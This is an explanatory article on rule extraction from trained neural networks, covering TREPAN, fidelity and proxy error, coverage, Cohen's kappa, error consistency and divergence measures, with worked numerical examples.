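# Proxy error as a test of whether extracted rules describe a neural network

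## What does it mean to say that extracted rules describe a network?

A neural network is a function that takes an input, such as a patient's test results, and returns an output, such as a diagnosis. It computes the output using hundreds or thousands of numerical weights (billions in large modern networks), which training adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of examples. The weights determine everything the network does, but a person learns very little from reading them, because the effect of one feature usually depends on the values of the others. Rule extraction methods turn a trained network into something readable, which may be a list of if-then rules, a decision tree, a logical formula, or an automaton (a diagram of states and the moves between them, used for networks that process sequences). The first method appeared in 1988, according to *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward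 Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers. Many more followed in the 1990s, then the field shrank, and it has grown again with the demand for explainable AI.

Researchers usually grade extracted rules by running them and the network on the same inputs and counting how often the outputs agree. A high count shows that the rules describe the network in one sense of "describe", but it shows much less about whether they describe it in a stronger sense.

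### A network small enough to check by hand

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, works through a network with five inputs, x1 to x5, each either true (1) or false (0), and a single output unit. The unit multiplies the inputs by the weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, adds up the results and subtracts 9. If the total is above zero the output is 1, otherwise 0. Three rules give the cases in which the output is 1:

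- x1, x2 and x3 are all true;
- x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false;
- x1 and x3 are true and x5 is false.

The second rule's conditions give 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, which is already above zero. Of the two inputs the rule leaves open, x3 can only add 4 and x4 adds nothing, so the output is 1 whatever their values. Without the condition on x5, the total can range from −3 to 5, so the shortened rule is wrong for some inputs. The three rules are equivalent to the network, meaning that they agree with it on every input in a stated domain, which here is all 32 combinations of five true-or-false inputs.

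Most extracted rule sets don't match the network on every input. Suppose someone drops the condition on x5 and writes "x1 is true, and so is x2 or x3". This version disagrees with the network on four combinations, those in which x1 and x5 are true along with exactly one of x2 and x3. It agrees on the other 28, or 87.5% of the total. Whether that makes it a good description depends on how often those four combinations occur and what the reader wants the description for. Both the full rule and the simplified one can make predictions in the network's place, which is why *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, calls such models interpretable proxies, or surrogates.

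### Querying the network or reading its units

One way to extract rules from a network is to treat it as a black box, recording its outputs for a set of inputs and fitting rules to those pairs. This requires no access to the weights, so it works on any network or other opaque model.

The other way uses the network's hidden units, which most networks have between input and output and which each compute a weighted sum. An internal method produces rules for each hidden unit and rules for the output in terms of the hidden units, then substitutes the first set into the second. In Craven's illustration, one hidden unit is on when x1 and x2 are true, another when x2, x3 and x4 are true, and a third when x5 is true. The output is on when any of the three units is on. Substitution gives rules in terms of the inputs alone, with the output on when (x1 and x2) or (x2 and x3 and x4) or x5 is true.

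Access to the weights reduces the number of rules to search. The sign of a weight shows which way an input pushes a unit, so the method never has to try both "x is true" and "x is false" as conditions for turning that unit on. With n inputs, the number of candidate rules falls from 3ⁿ to 2ⁿ, which for ten inputs is a drop from 59,049 to 1,024. But the method assumes that every hidden unit is close to fully on or fully off. If units often take values in between, the rules can misdescribe the network even though they were derived from its weights.

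The names for these routes vary. El Mekkaoui and colleagues use the field's traditional terms, "pedagogical" for black-box methods and "decompositional" for unit-by-unit ones, and call methods "eclectic" if they examine the units but produce only input-to-output rules. Houben and colleagues sort methods by access into white-box, gray-box and black-box. Craven calls the unit-by-unit approach "local", which can now confuse readers because recent reviews use "local" for an explanation of a single prediction.

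### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995) presented TREPAN, a black-box method that turns a network into a decision tree. A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class. Craven and Shavlik treated extraction as an ordinary learning problem in which the function to learn is the network's.

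TREPAN first labels every training example with the network's output, and doesn't use the true labels after that. It then grows the tree from the top down. In ordinary tree learners, each test divides the examples among more branches, so the lowest tests are chosen using only a few examples. TREPAN can generate more. It draws a random value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training set, keeps only values that satisfy the tests higher up the branch, and has the network label the result. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples, real and generated, before choosing each test. Because TREPAN models each feature separately, some generated inputs may combine values that never occur together in practice.

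The tests themselves can take an "m-of-n" form, which an input passes when at least m of n listed conditions hold. To decide which part of the tree to extend next, TREPAN scores each node n by

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the estimated share of those on which tree and network agree. A node that receives 40% of inputs and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. One that receives only 10% but agrees on half scores 0.05, and TREPAN expands it first. Growth stops at a node once the sampled labels give 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs there belong to one class. It stops altogether at 15 internal nodes, a cap that Craven and Shavlik set to keep the trees readable.

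They tried the method on four data sets: votes in the US Congress, heart disease, promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene starts) and protein-coding regions of DNA. The networks were small by modern standards, with at most one hidden layer of 40 units. For comparison, they trained conventional trees on the true labels using C4.5, a standard algorithm. All figures below come from test examples held back from training.

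| Data set | Network correct | TREPAN tree correct | C4.5 tree correct | TREPAN tree agrees with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The last column shows what Craven and Shavlik call fidelity. Although the extracted trees took all their labels from a network, they were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four data sets, and the difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. They were also smaller, with about 10 internal nodes on the protein-coding data compared with 155 for C4.5.

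### Three comparisons

The table contains three comparisons. Comparing the network with the truth shows how well the network does its task, and comparing the rules with the truth shows how well the rules would do the same task alone. Only the comparison between the rules and the network is evidence of whether the rules describe the network.

The promoter row shows that a tree's accuracy can differ from its fidelity to the network. The tree matched the true labels on 87.6% of test examples and the network's predictions on 85.7%, so it described the DNA slightly better than it described the network.

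When a task has only two classes, the tree and network disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other right, so we can calculate how many mistakes they share from their error rates and how often they disagree. On promoters, the network was wrong on 9.4% of examples and the tree on 12.4%, and they disagreed on 14.3%. The two error rates add up to 21.8%, which counts shared mistakes twice. Subtracting the disagreements leaves 7.5%, so both were wrong on about 3.8% of the test set, and the tree reproduced roughly 40% of the network's mistakes. The same calculation for the voting data gives shared mistakes of about 6.5%, more than four fifths of the network's 7.8% error. The voting tree is therefore a good guide to where the network goes wrong and the promoter tree a poor one, which would be hard to tell from their accuracies of 90.8% and 87.6%.

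### Predicting the outputs and computing by the rules

Craven defines the goal of extraction as a comprehensible description that closely approximates the network's "predictive behavior". *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) presents rule extraction as a search for rules that accurately describe the network's "reasoning process". The second is a much stronger claim, because rules can predict a network's output without resembling how the network computes it.

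The five-input network shows this gap, because two different descriptions match it on all 32 inputs. One is its set of three rules. The other is a single rule that requires x1 to be true and at least two of these conditions to hold: x2 is true, x3 is true, x5 is false. The first description checks three lists of conditions in turn, while the second checks one condition and then counts. The network adds weighted numbers and compares the total with a threshold. The counting rule is arguably closer to this, since the weights on x2, x3 and x5 are all of size 4 and so each condition counts equally. That argument depends on the weights, and further tests of outputs could not favour either description because both already match the network on every possible input.

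Anyone making a claim about mechanism must therefore specify which internal states of the network correspond to which steps of the rules. d'Avila Garcez and Odense show that without restrictions on this correspondence, a network that always settles into one state can "encode" any set of logical statements. One can simply define the state to stand for exactly the situations in which the statements are true. Since this works equally well for every set of statements, calling it an encoding is meaningless. They compare the problem to the philosopher John Searle's complaint that, on a loose enough definition of running a program, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar. They propose restricting which correspondences count. Evidence that a permitted one holds must then come from the network's internals.

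Internal extraction partly achieves this, since each intermediate rule refers to a specific unit. The agreement score doesn't reflect this because it compares only final outputs. Two wrong intermediate rules whose errors cancel would not lower the score.

The two claims are easy to confuse because people tend to want the stronger one. Craven and Shavlik motivate their work partly by saying that users must understand how a system reaches its decisions in order to trust it, but their fidelity figures measure how often the tree reaches the same decisions as the network. Matching decisions is enough for some purposes. For example, a hospital that wants to predict which patients a network will flag may not need to know how the network decides.

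### Fidelity, faithfulness and the other criteria

Researchers use the terms for how well rules describe a network inconsistently. El Mekkaoui and colleagues clearly define fidelity as the accuracy of the rules with respect to the network's predictions. But in *Symbols and Neurons*, a large review from July 2026, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano use "fidelity", "faithfulness" and "causal faithfulness" side by side. In one place they write that an extracted model should "faithfully reproduce" the network's decisions, which concerns outputs. In another they warn of a gap between the faithfulness and the plausibility of written explanations, which may not reflect internal mechanisms at all.

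*Proxy accuracy* here means the share of test inputs on which the rules give the same output as the network. Most papers call this fidelity. *Proxy error* is the share on which the outputs differ or, when outputs are numbers, a measure of the distance between them. *Mechanistic faithfulness* means that the intermediate steps of the rules correspond to the network's internal computation. "Faithfulness" alone could mean either proxy accuracy or mechanistic faithfulness, so it is best avoided.

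Proxy accuracy belongs to a list of criteria for judging extracted rules that dates back to the 1990s. Accuracy is how often the rules are right about the task. It is called *task accuracy* here, always with a note of whether it is the rules' or the network's. Consistency is whether rules extracted after separate training sessions give the same predictions. Comprehensibility is how easily a person can understand the rules, though researchers usually measure their size instead, such as the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. El Mekkaoui and colleagues add completeness, or *coverage*, which is the share of inputs that the rules cover. Houben and colleagues note that the criteria usually conflict, since a more accurate rule set may have to be more complex.

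### Rule extraction now

Stan and colleagues define extraction much as Craven did. The procedure leaves the network unchanged and returns a description with an explicit, readable meaning whose predictive behaviour approximates the network's "on a target distribution". The last phrase is an important addition because it ties the claim to a particular source of inputs. Of the 273 studies they reviewed, published between January 2017 and June 2025, 79 extract symbolic descriptions from networks after training. The rest add symbolic knowledge during training or build it into the architecture. These approaches have been growing, while extraction has levelled off, with 37 extraction studies in 2020–2022 and 35 from 2023 to mid-2025.

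Rule sets and trees are still the most common product. Stan and colleagues report that compact ones often reach high fidelity on tabular data. On images and other high-dimensional inputs, the rule set either grows too large to read or covers only individual cases. They also find that evaluation practices differ between studies and that few studies test explanations on people.

The score now also has a use outside research. Stan and colleagues give a checklist that links symbolic explanations to legal duties. It lists fidelity and coverage figures among the minimum evidence that a provider should keep to meet the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act. That evidence also includes the model version and a fingerprint of the data set.

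## How are proxy accuracy and proxy error calculated?

Let f(x) be the network's output for an input x, and r(x) the output of the extracted rules. The proxy error is the probability that the two differ when x comes from a stated test distribution D:

proxy error = P(r(x) ≠ f(x)), with x drawn from D.

Proxy accuracy is one minus proxy error. Researchers can rarely calculate proxy error exactly, so they estimate it as the share of disagreements among n inputs drawn from D. The same calculation is used in knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measure the share of agreements, which they call average top-1 agreement because it compares the class that each model ranks highest. *Adaptive Distillation* (2021) uses the share of disagreements.

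The score has no definite value until someone specifies D. The simplified rule for Craven's five-input network has a proxy error of 12.5% if all 32 input combinations are equally likely. If each input is instead true with probability p, independently of the others, the proxy error is p² × 2p(1 − p), or 2p³(1 − p), because the rule fails when x1 and x5 are true along with exactly one of x2 and x3. With the same rule and network, the proxy error is therefore 0.18% for p = 0.1 and 21.1% for p = 0.75.

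Papers don't always make clear whether they compare the rules with the network's outputs or with the true labels. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) avoids the words "fidelity" and "completeness" because other papers often use them to mean agreement with the training data.

### A worked example

Suppose we run a network and a rule set on 1,000 inputs. The network labels 100 of them positive. The rules label 80 positive, and the network agrees on 70 of those.

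| | Network: positive | Network: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: positive | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rules: negative | 30 | 890 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The outputs match on 70 + 890 = 960 inputs, so proxy accuracy is 96% and proxy error is 4%. Most of the matches are negatives, and rules that labelled every input negative would have a proxy accuracy of 90%.

Precision and recall measure how well the rules handle the positives. Precision is the share of the rules' positives that the network also labels positive, which is 70/80 = 87.5%. Recall is the share of the network's positives that the rules also label positive, which is 70/100 = 70%. Some papers combine them in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 77.8% here. An online catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, includes another option, calculating agreement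 separately for each class. The rules agree with the network on 70% of the inputs it labels positive and 98.9% of those it labels negative.

Precision and proxy accuracy both depend on the mix of positives and negatives in the test set. Suppose we test the same rules on 100 inputs that the network labels positive and 100 that it labels negative. If the rules match the same share of each class as before, they match 70 of the positives and about one negative. Precision rises to 98.4%, while proxy accuracy falls to 84.4%.

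*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses balanced samples like this to test rules for when particular internal features of a language model become active. It warns of another reason the method favours recall over precision. A random sample of inactive cases will contain few inputs that look like the active cases but leave the feature off, and those are the inputs on which an overly broad rule would fail.

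### Scoring a single rule

A rule of the form "if A, then the output is c" makes no claim about inputs that don't satisfy A, so overall agreement is the wrong measure for it. Three quantities describe it instead:

- precision = P(f(x) = c, given that x satisfies A)
- recall = P(x satisfies A, given that f(x) = c)
- support = P(x satisfies A)

Support is the share of the data that a rule applies to. For example, *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) extracts rules from networks that classify the points of a graph. It reports a rule that applies to 280 of 700 points, so the rule's support is 40%.

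*Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026) calculates precision and recall for a different type of rule, which uses neuron activations to predict whether an image has some visual feature. The arithmetic is the same, except that the presence of the feature replaces the network's output. In its example, 4,000 of 7,203 test images have the feature. One rule matches 2,931 images, of which 2,900 have the feature, so its precision is 98.94% and its recall is 72.5%. Another matches 1,321 images, of which 1,100 have the feature, so its precision is 83.27% and its recall is 27.5%. No image can match both rules, because one requires a certain neuron's activation to be at most 4.32 and the other requires it to be higher, so we can add the counts. Together they match 4,252 images, including all 4,000 that have the feature, for a precision of 94.1%.

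A precise rule may still miss most of the cases it is supposed to describe. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025), a replication study, extracted rules of this kind from several networks. On test data, the rules for one network had an average precision of 99.37% but an average recall of only 46.08%. The rules for a second network had almost the same average precision, 99.64%, but an average recall of 83.98%. Judged by precision alone, the two sets of rules would seem equally good.

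### False positives alone

In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) score explanations using a single number that ignores recall. They consider a lender that must explain each refusal but wants to keep its model secret. The model is a set of rules, not a neural network, and a positive output means refusal. If one of its rules is "income below 5K", the lender can tell a 19-year-old applicant that it refuses people with "income below 5K and age 20 or under". This is true, but it hides that the age condition is unnecessary.

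Zhong and colleagues measure the faithfulness of such explanations by their false positive rate, the share of the inputs the model labels negative that match an explanation. On three credit data sets, the rate was zero for every method except LIME, a widely used technique that fits a simple approximation to the model around one input at a time. LIME's rates were 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%.

The other methods scored zero because each takes a rule from the model and either leaves it unchanged or adds conditions, which can only reduce the number of people who match. Even conditions chosen at random scored zero. An explanation that fitted a single applicant would also score zero, even if the model refused thousands of others. In the 1,000-input example, the rules have a false positive rate of 10/900, or 1.1%. Replacing them with a rule that matches just one of the network's positives would lower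 that rate to zero, but it would also lower recall from 70% to 1%.

The rate can also make frequent errors look rare, because its denominator is the number of negatives, which is often large. With a rate of 1.1%, the rules can still be wrong in 12.5% of the cases they label positive.

The false positive rate makes sense for the lender's purpose, since the question is whether an explanation is ever false. Zhong and colleagues separately plot the share of positives that the explanations cover, and they count a lower share as better because it reveals less. But a false positive rate of zero can't show that a set of rules describes a model. To assess how well an attacker has copied the model, they use the share of test inputs on which the copy and the model agree, which is proxy accuracy.

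### Combining rules that overlap or conflict

In a decision tree, each input reaches exactly one leaf, so proxy accuracy is the sum of support times precision over all leaves. If the rules in the 1,000-input example formed a tree with one positive and one negative leaf, the sum would be 0.08 × 0.875 + 0.92 × 0.967 = 0.96.

Other rule sets need a procedure for choosing between rules. In an ordered list, the first rule that matches decides the output. Sabbatini and Calegari (2022) point out in *Evaluation Metrics for Symbolic Knowledge Extracted from Machine Learning Black Boxes* that the fourth rule in such a list has the unwritten condition that the first three don't apply. We should therefore calculate its precision only on inputs that none of those three match. Its precision on all inputs that satisfy its written conditions may be quite different.

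In an unordered rule set, an input may match several rules with different outputs, or none. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju and Caruana, 2017) presents a method called BETA that handles both cases. When several rules match, BETA uses the one that agrees with the black-box model most often. When none match, it outputs the label that the model most often assigns to the training examples that no rule matches.

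While searching for rules, BETA doesn't measure error by comparing final outputs. It goes through the rules one at a time, counts the inputs that match each rule but receive a different label from the model, and adds up the counts. This total can differ from the number of disagreements in either direction:

- An input that matches two correct rules and one wrong one adds 1 to the total, even if the tie-break selects a correct rule.
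- An input that matches no rule adds nothing, even if the default label is wrong.

An empty rule set would have a total of zero, so BETA also rewards coverage and penalises overlap. Lakkaraju and Caruana report results using the agreement rate, which does compare final outputs.

How much the tie-break matters depends on how often overlapping rules conflict. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) measured conflict for rules learned directly from data, as the strongest disagreement among all the rules matching an input. On most data sets the overlapping rules gave similar probabilities, though on three the conflicts were noticeably larger. On another eight, no rules overlapped. Rules extracted from a network may behave differently, so the tie-break should be reported with the score.

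### Inputs that no rule covers

How uncovered inputs are handled can change the score far more than the choice of tie-break. Suppose the rule set in the 1,000-input example contains rules only for the positive class. It then covers only the 80 inputs it labels positive, or 8%, and the other 920 can be handled in different ways.

| Treatment of the 920 uncovered inputs | Calculation | Proxy accuracy |
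|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 70/80 | 87.5% |
| Count them as disagreements | 70/1,000 | 7% |
| Label them negative by default | (70 + 890)/1,000 | 96% |

In general, if c is the coverage, a the agreement on covered inputs and d the share of uncovered inputs on which the default label matches the network, the three scores are a, ac and ac + d(1 − c). The last score can be high because most of the agreements come from the default label. In this example, the default accounts for 890 of the 960 agreements.

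The treatment of uncovered inputs can greatly change how extraction methods compare. In *CORTEX*, Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025) compared six methods on eight data sets and counted uncovered inputs as disagreements. On a data set of page blocks, the REFNE method covered 35.3% of inputs and had a fidelity of 34.3%, so it agreed with the network on about 97% of the inputs it covered. Another method, C4.5-PANE, covered every input and had a fidelity of 98.0%. REFNE therefore looks far worse than C4.5-PANE if we count uncovered inputs as disagreements, but almost equal to it if we drop them. On a data set of mushrooms, REFNE produced no rules, so its fidelity was zero and would be undefined if we dropped uncovered inputs. Kopanja and colleagues attribute REFNE's poor coverage to a limit of three features per rule.

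Measuring coverage also requires a set of inputs. Sabbatini and Calegari describe either counting the examples in a data set that match at least one rule or sampling points across the whole input space. Sampling takes more work when there are many features, and the result may mean little if real data occupy only a small part of the space. They add that even a simple rule with perfect accuracy is useless if it covers only a tiny region.

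Despite this, a score that the same researchers published later leaves coverage out. Sabbatini and Calegari, in *Symbolic Knowledge-Extraction Evaluation Metrics* (2023), propose the FiRe score, for which lower is better:

FiRe = p × ⌈m/ψ⌉ × m^0.05.

Here p is the prediction error, m is the number of rules, and ψ is set by the user according to how much extra length is tolerable (the brackets mean rounding up). With ψ = 1, one rule with an average error of 40 scores 40, and four rules with an average error of 5 score 21.4. Sabbatini and Calegari argue that in some applications a few accurate, readable rules matter more than a complete set. That is reasonable, but if p is averaged only over the inputs the rules cover, adding conditions that exclude difficult cases can improve the score. They also allow p to be measured against either the network's outputs or the data, and a FiRe score is evidence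 about the network only in the first case.

People may not read all of a long rule set, so it helps to know how much the first few rules cover. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules* reports this for two methods on networks that classify scientific papers by their citation links. On the Citeseer data, the ten most widely applicable rules covered 85.5% of the papers for its own method and 20.4% for the rival method.

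### Numerical outputs

When the network outputs a number, such as a price, exact agreement is too strict a test. Researchers measure distance instead, most often with the mean squared error:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (r(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))².

The mean absolute error averages the sizes of the differences without squaring them, which gives large errors less weight. Both depend on the units, so an MSE of 6.5 could be tiny or enormous. R-squared removes the units by comparing the squared errors with the spread of the network's outputs around their mean f̄:

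R² = 1 − Σ (f(xᵢ) − r(xᵢ))² / Σ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)².

Suppose the network outputs 10, 20, 30 and 40 for four inputs and the rules output 12, 18, 33 and 37. The squared errors add up to 26, so the MSE is 6.5. The squared deviations of the network's outputs from their mean of 25 add up to 500, so R² is 1 − 26/500 = 0.948. If the network's outputs were instead 24, 25, 25 and 26, and the rules missed them by the same amounts, the MSE would still be 6.5, but R² would fall to −12. A wide range of test inputs can therefore produce a high R² even if the individual errors are large enough to matter.

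The DFKI catalogue also lists correlation, which is a weaker test because it ignores scale. Rules that always output twice the network's value would correlate perfectly with the network.

### Labels that agree while probabilities differ

Many classifiers output a probability for each class, and the label is simply the class with the highest one. Comparing labels discards the rest. The usual measure that keeps it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the network gives class j the probability pⱼ and the rules give it qⱼ,

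KL(p‖q) = Σ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ).

KL divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Stanton and colleagues average it over test inputs and report it alongside label agreement. It can be a problem for rule extraction because it becomes infinite if the rules give zero probability to a class to which the network gives a nonzero probability. If a rule outputs only a label and we treat that label as having a probability of 1, every other class gets zero.

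The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the problem by comparing both sets of probabilities with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

With natural logarithms it never exceeds log 2, about 0.693. It also treats network and rules symmetrically, which KL doesn't.

Two cases with two classes show how far apart labels and probabilities can be:

| Network | Rules | Same label? | KL | JS |
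|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.99, 0.01) | Yes | 1.57 | 0.188 |
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | No | 0.0008 | 0.0002 |

In the top row, the network gives the classes almost equal probabilities while the rules give one class a probability close to 1, yet this counts as a success under label agreement. The bottom row counts as a failure even though the probabilities are nearly the same. The rules in the bottom row would be much more useful to someone who wants to know which cases the network is uncertain about.

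Label agreement and measures that compare probabilities can rank real models in opposite orders. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) compared two ways of training a language model to imitate a teacher: supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation, in which the student trains on text that it generates itself. The student's most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) matched the teacher's 94.25% of the time with fine-tuning and 93.82% with distillation. But fine-tuning also had the higher JS divergence, 0.01720 compared with 0.01468, so its probabilities were further from the teacher's. The same reversal occurred with models that process images as well as text. The gaps in label agreement are small, and the inputs weren't identical because each student was tested on text it had generated. Still, the result shows that label agreement can't replace a comparison of probabilities.

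Probabilities also matter when the network chooses its output at random, as language models often do. Suppose a network picks action A with probability 0.7 and action B with probability 0.3. The best fixed rule, "always A", will match a single recorded choice only 70% of the time. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that scoring against one recorded choice counts the network's own randomness as error in the imitation. It therefore compares the score with how often a second run of the network would match the first. In this example, that is 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, which is lower than the fixed rule's 70%. The paper makes this comparison using balanced accuracy, which gives each action equal weight however often it occurs.

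### Testing on inputs not used for extraction

A table listing the network's output for every input used in extraction would agree with the network perfectly on those inputs but give no predictions for any others. Rule extraction methods can overfit in a similar but milder way, because they choose conditions that separate the examples used for extraction, and some of those conditions reflect chance patterns in that sample.

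Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, measured how much fidelity is overestimated when it is calculated on training data. They trained networks on 25 two-class data sets and extracted decision trees from them. For each leaf, they estimated fidelity as the share of its training examples to which the network gave the leaf's label, then compared the estimates with agreement on test data. The estimates were on average 6 percentage points too high. On the sonar data, which has only 208 examples but about 60 features, they were 19 points too high, and agreement on test data was 71.5%.

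Johansson and colleagues held back a third of the training data to correct the estimates. This reduced the average gap to less than one point and let them give a realistic range for each rule's fidelity. For a network that predicts whether a molecule blocks a certain enzyme, they estimated one rule's fidelity at 96.1% to 100% and another's at 45.1% to 65.6%.

The rules must be scored on inputs that weren't used to build them, and holding those inputs out of the network's training isn't enough to ensure this. Kopanja and colleagues trained their networks on 70% of the data and then built the rules from the remaining test data. Their ordinary decision tree has a fidelity of exactly 1.0 on all eight data sets, including one with 29 classes, which strongly suggests that they scored the tree on the same inputs they used to build it. If so, the fidelity figures for the other methods, including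 REFNE and C4.5-PANE, are probably too high too.

The same problem arises if someone extracts many rule sets, keeps the one with the best test score and reports that score. Testing the chosen rules on a further set of unused inputs solves it. These inputs are usually easier to obtain than test data for the task itself, because the network provides the labels and nobody needs to know the correct answers.

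## How high would the score be if the rules had learned nothing about the network?

In the 1,000-input example, the extracted rules agree with the network on 96% of inputs. A rule that labels every input negative agrees on 90%, and writing it requires knowing only that positives are rare. The extracted rules reduce the number of disagreements from 100 to 40, a real improvement of 60%, but a smaller one than readers might assume from the 96% agreement.

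### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, a statistic from psychology for comparing two people who sort the same items, uses a slightly different baseline. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement pₑ that would arise if both sides kept their overall shares of positives and negatives but assigned them to inputs at random:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

The rules label 8% of inputs positive and the network 10%, so pₑ = 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.836. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.836)/(1 − 0.836), or about 0.76. For the constant rule, pₑ = 0 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90 = 0.90, which equals its observed agreement, so its kappa is 0. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

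Kappa depends less on the mix of classes than proxy accuracy does. On the balanced sample, proxy accuracy fell to 84.4%, while kappa fell only from 0.76 to 0.69.

Kappa becomes unstable when one class is very rare, because its denominator is close to zero. Suppose the network and the rules each label 10 of 1,000 inputs positive. If they have five of those positives in common, agreement is 99% and kappa is 0.49. One more shared positive raises agreement only to 99.2%, but it raises kappa to 0.60.

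### Two accurate models have to agree

Kappa corrects for the mix of classes, but the rules can also agree with the network without having learned anything about it. If both are usually right, they usually give the same answer.

Let a be the network's task accuracy and b the rules' task accuracy. The earlier calculation of shared mistakes for the promoter data works for any two-class task. If s is the share of inputs on which both are wrong, then

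agreement = a + b − 1 + 2s.

The shared errors s can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates. They can't be negative either, and if a + b is below 1, some errors have to overlap. This gives the limits that Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, derive for any two decision makers:

|a + b − 1| ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |a − b|.

If the network and the rules are both 95% accurate, they agree on at least 90% of inputs, even when the rules were written without any knowledge of the network. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%.

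Cohen's kappa doesn't detect this. If the two classes are equally common and the errors fall evenly on both, chance agreement is 50%, and the textbook rules have a kappa of (0.905 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.81. That is higher than the extracted rules' kappa of 0.76 in the 1,000-input example.

Geirhos and colleagues avoid the problem with a measure they call error consistency, which applies kappa's formula to whether each answer is right or wrong instead of to the labels. Chance agreement becomes ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 0.905 for the textbook rules, so these rules score 0.

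With more than two classes, two wrong answers can differ. The lower limit is then a + b − 1, or zero if that is negative, while the upper limit stays the same. For two models that are each 95% accurate, the lower limit is still 90%. For two models that are each 30% accurate, it falls from 40% with two classes to zero with three or more.

Chance agreement also falls as the number of classes grows. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, assume that wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options. With k classes, two independent models with accuracies a and b would then agree on a fraction ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1) of inputs. If both models are 50% accurate, they would agree on half of all inputs with two classes, but on only 28% with ten.

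A measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) uses this and keeps the form of kappa. Unlike error consistency, it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the models' probabilities when they are available, defining observed agreement as the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. With two classes and plain labels, CAPA and error consistency are identical.

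A drawback of using CAPA to judge rules is that even a perfect copy of the network would score below 1, just as the network that chose between two actions at random matched its own second run only 58% of the time. Anyone using CAPA this way should also calculate the network's score against itself.

### The inputs that the network gets wrong

Rules can match the network on inputs it gets right just by being correct. A match on an input the network gets wrong is much better evidence that the rules contain information about this network, because rules that describe only the task would tend to give the correct answer instead. Geirhos and colleagues named their measure "error consistency" for this reason, although it also counts shared correct answers.

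We can measure this directly as the share of the network's errors that the rules reproduce, P(r(x) = f(x), given that f(x) is wrong). In a two-class task, this share equals s/(1 − a). The table gives both measures for the TREPAN trees, calculated from the accuracies and agreement rates that Craven and Shavlik reported.

| Data set | Agreement if errors were independent | Observed agreement | Error consistency | Share of network's errors reproduced |
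|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 71.9% | 94.1% | 0.79 | 90% |
| Promoters | 80.5% | 85.7% | 0.27 | 40% |
| Protein coding | 86.5% | 92.4% | 0.44 | 58% |
| Voting | 84.4% | 95.9% | 0.74 | 83% |

The heart disease and protein-coding trees have almost the same proxy accuracy, but the heart disease tree reproduces nine tenths of its network's errors and the protein-coding tree less than six tenths. The protein-coding network is right 94.1% of the time, so a reasonably accurate tree will often agree with it even if the tree has learned nothing from the network.

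Rules can reproduce many of the network's errors just by being wrong often. In a two-class task, rules that are always wrong reproduce all of them. If the rules' errors are independent of the network's, the share they reproduce equals their own error rate. For the promoter tree, that would be 12.4%, compared with the 40% observed. It also helps to report how often the rules agree with the network on inputs the network gets right, which for this tree is about 90%.

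Unlike proxy accuracy, the measure needs true labels, and it is based on few cases. A network with 95% accuracy makes about 50 errors on 1,000 test inputs. If the rules reproduce 30 of them, the estimate is 60%, give or take 14 percentage points. The network would make more errors on harder inputs. Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image classifiers mostly on altered pictures, such as line drawings and silhouettes, because both were close to perfect on ordinary photographs. But harder inputs come from a different distribution, so the result may not hold for the original one.

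Assuming independent errors sets the baseline too low, because some inputs are hard to classify by any method, such as a blurred photograph or test results typical of a disease the patient doesn't have. Rules built without the network will tend to fail on many of the same inputs as the network. The two accuracies don't determine how many, so the baseline has to come from a control.

### Rules from the true labels and from a second network

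For the first control, we learn a rule set from the true labels instead of the network's outputs, using the same algorithm, inputs and size limit. We then measure how often these rules agree with the network. Their agreement comes from learning the task, so only the extra agreement that the extracted rules achieve can come from the network.

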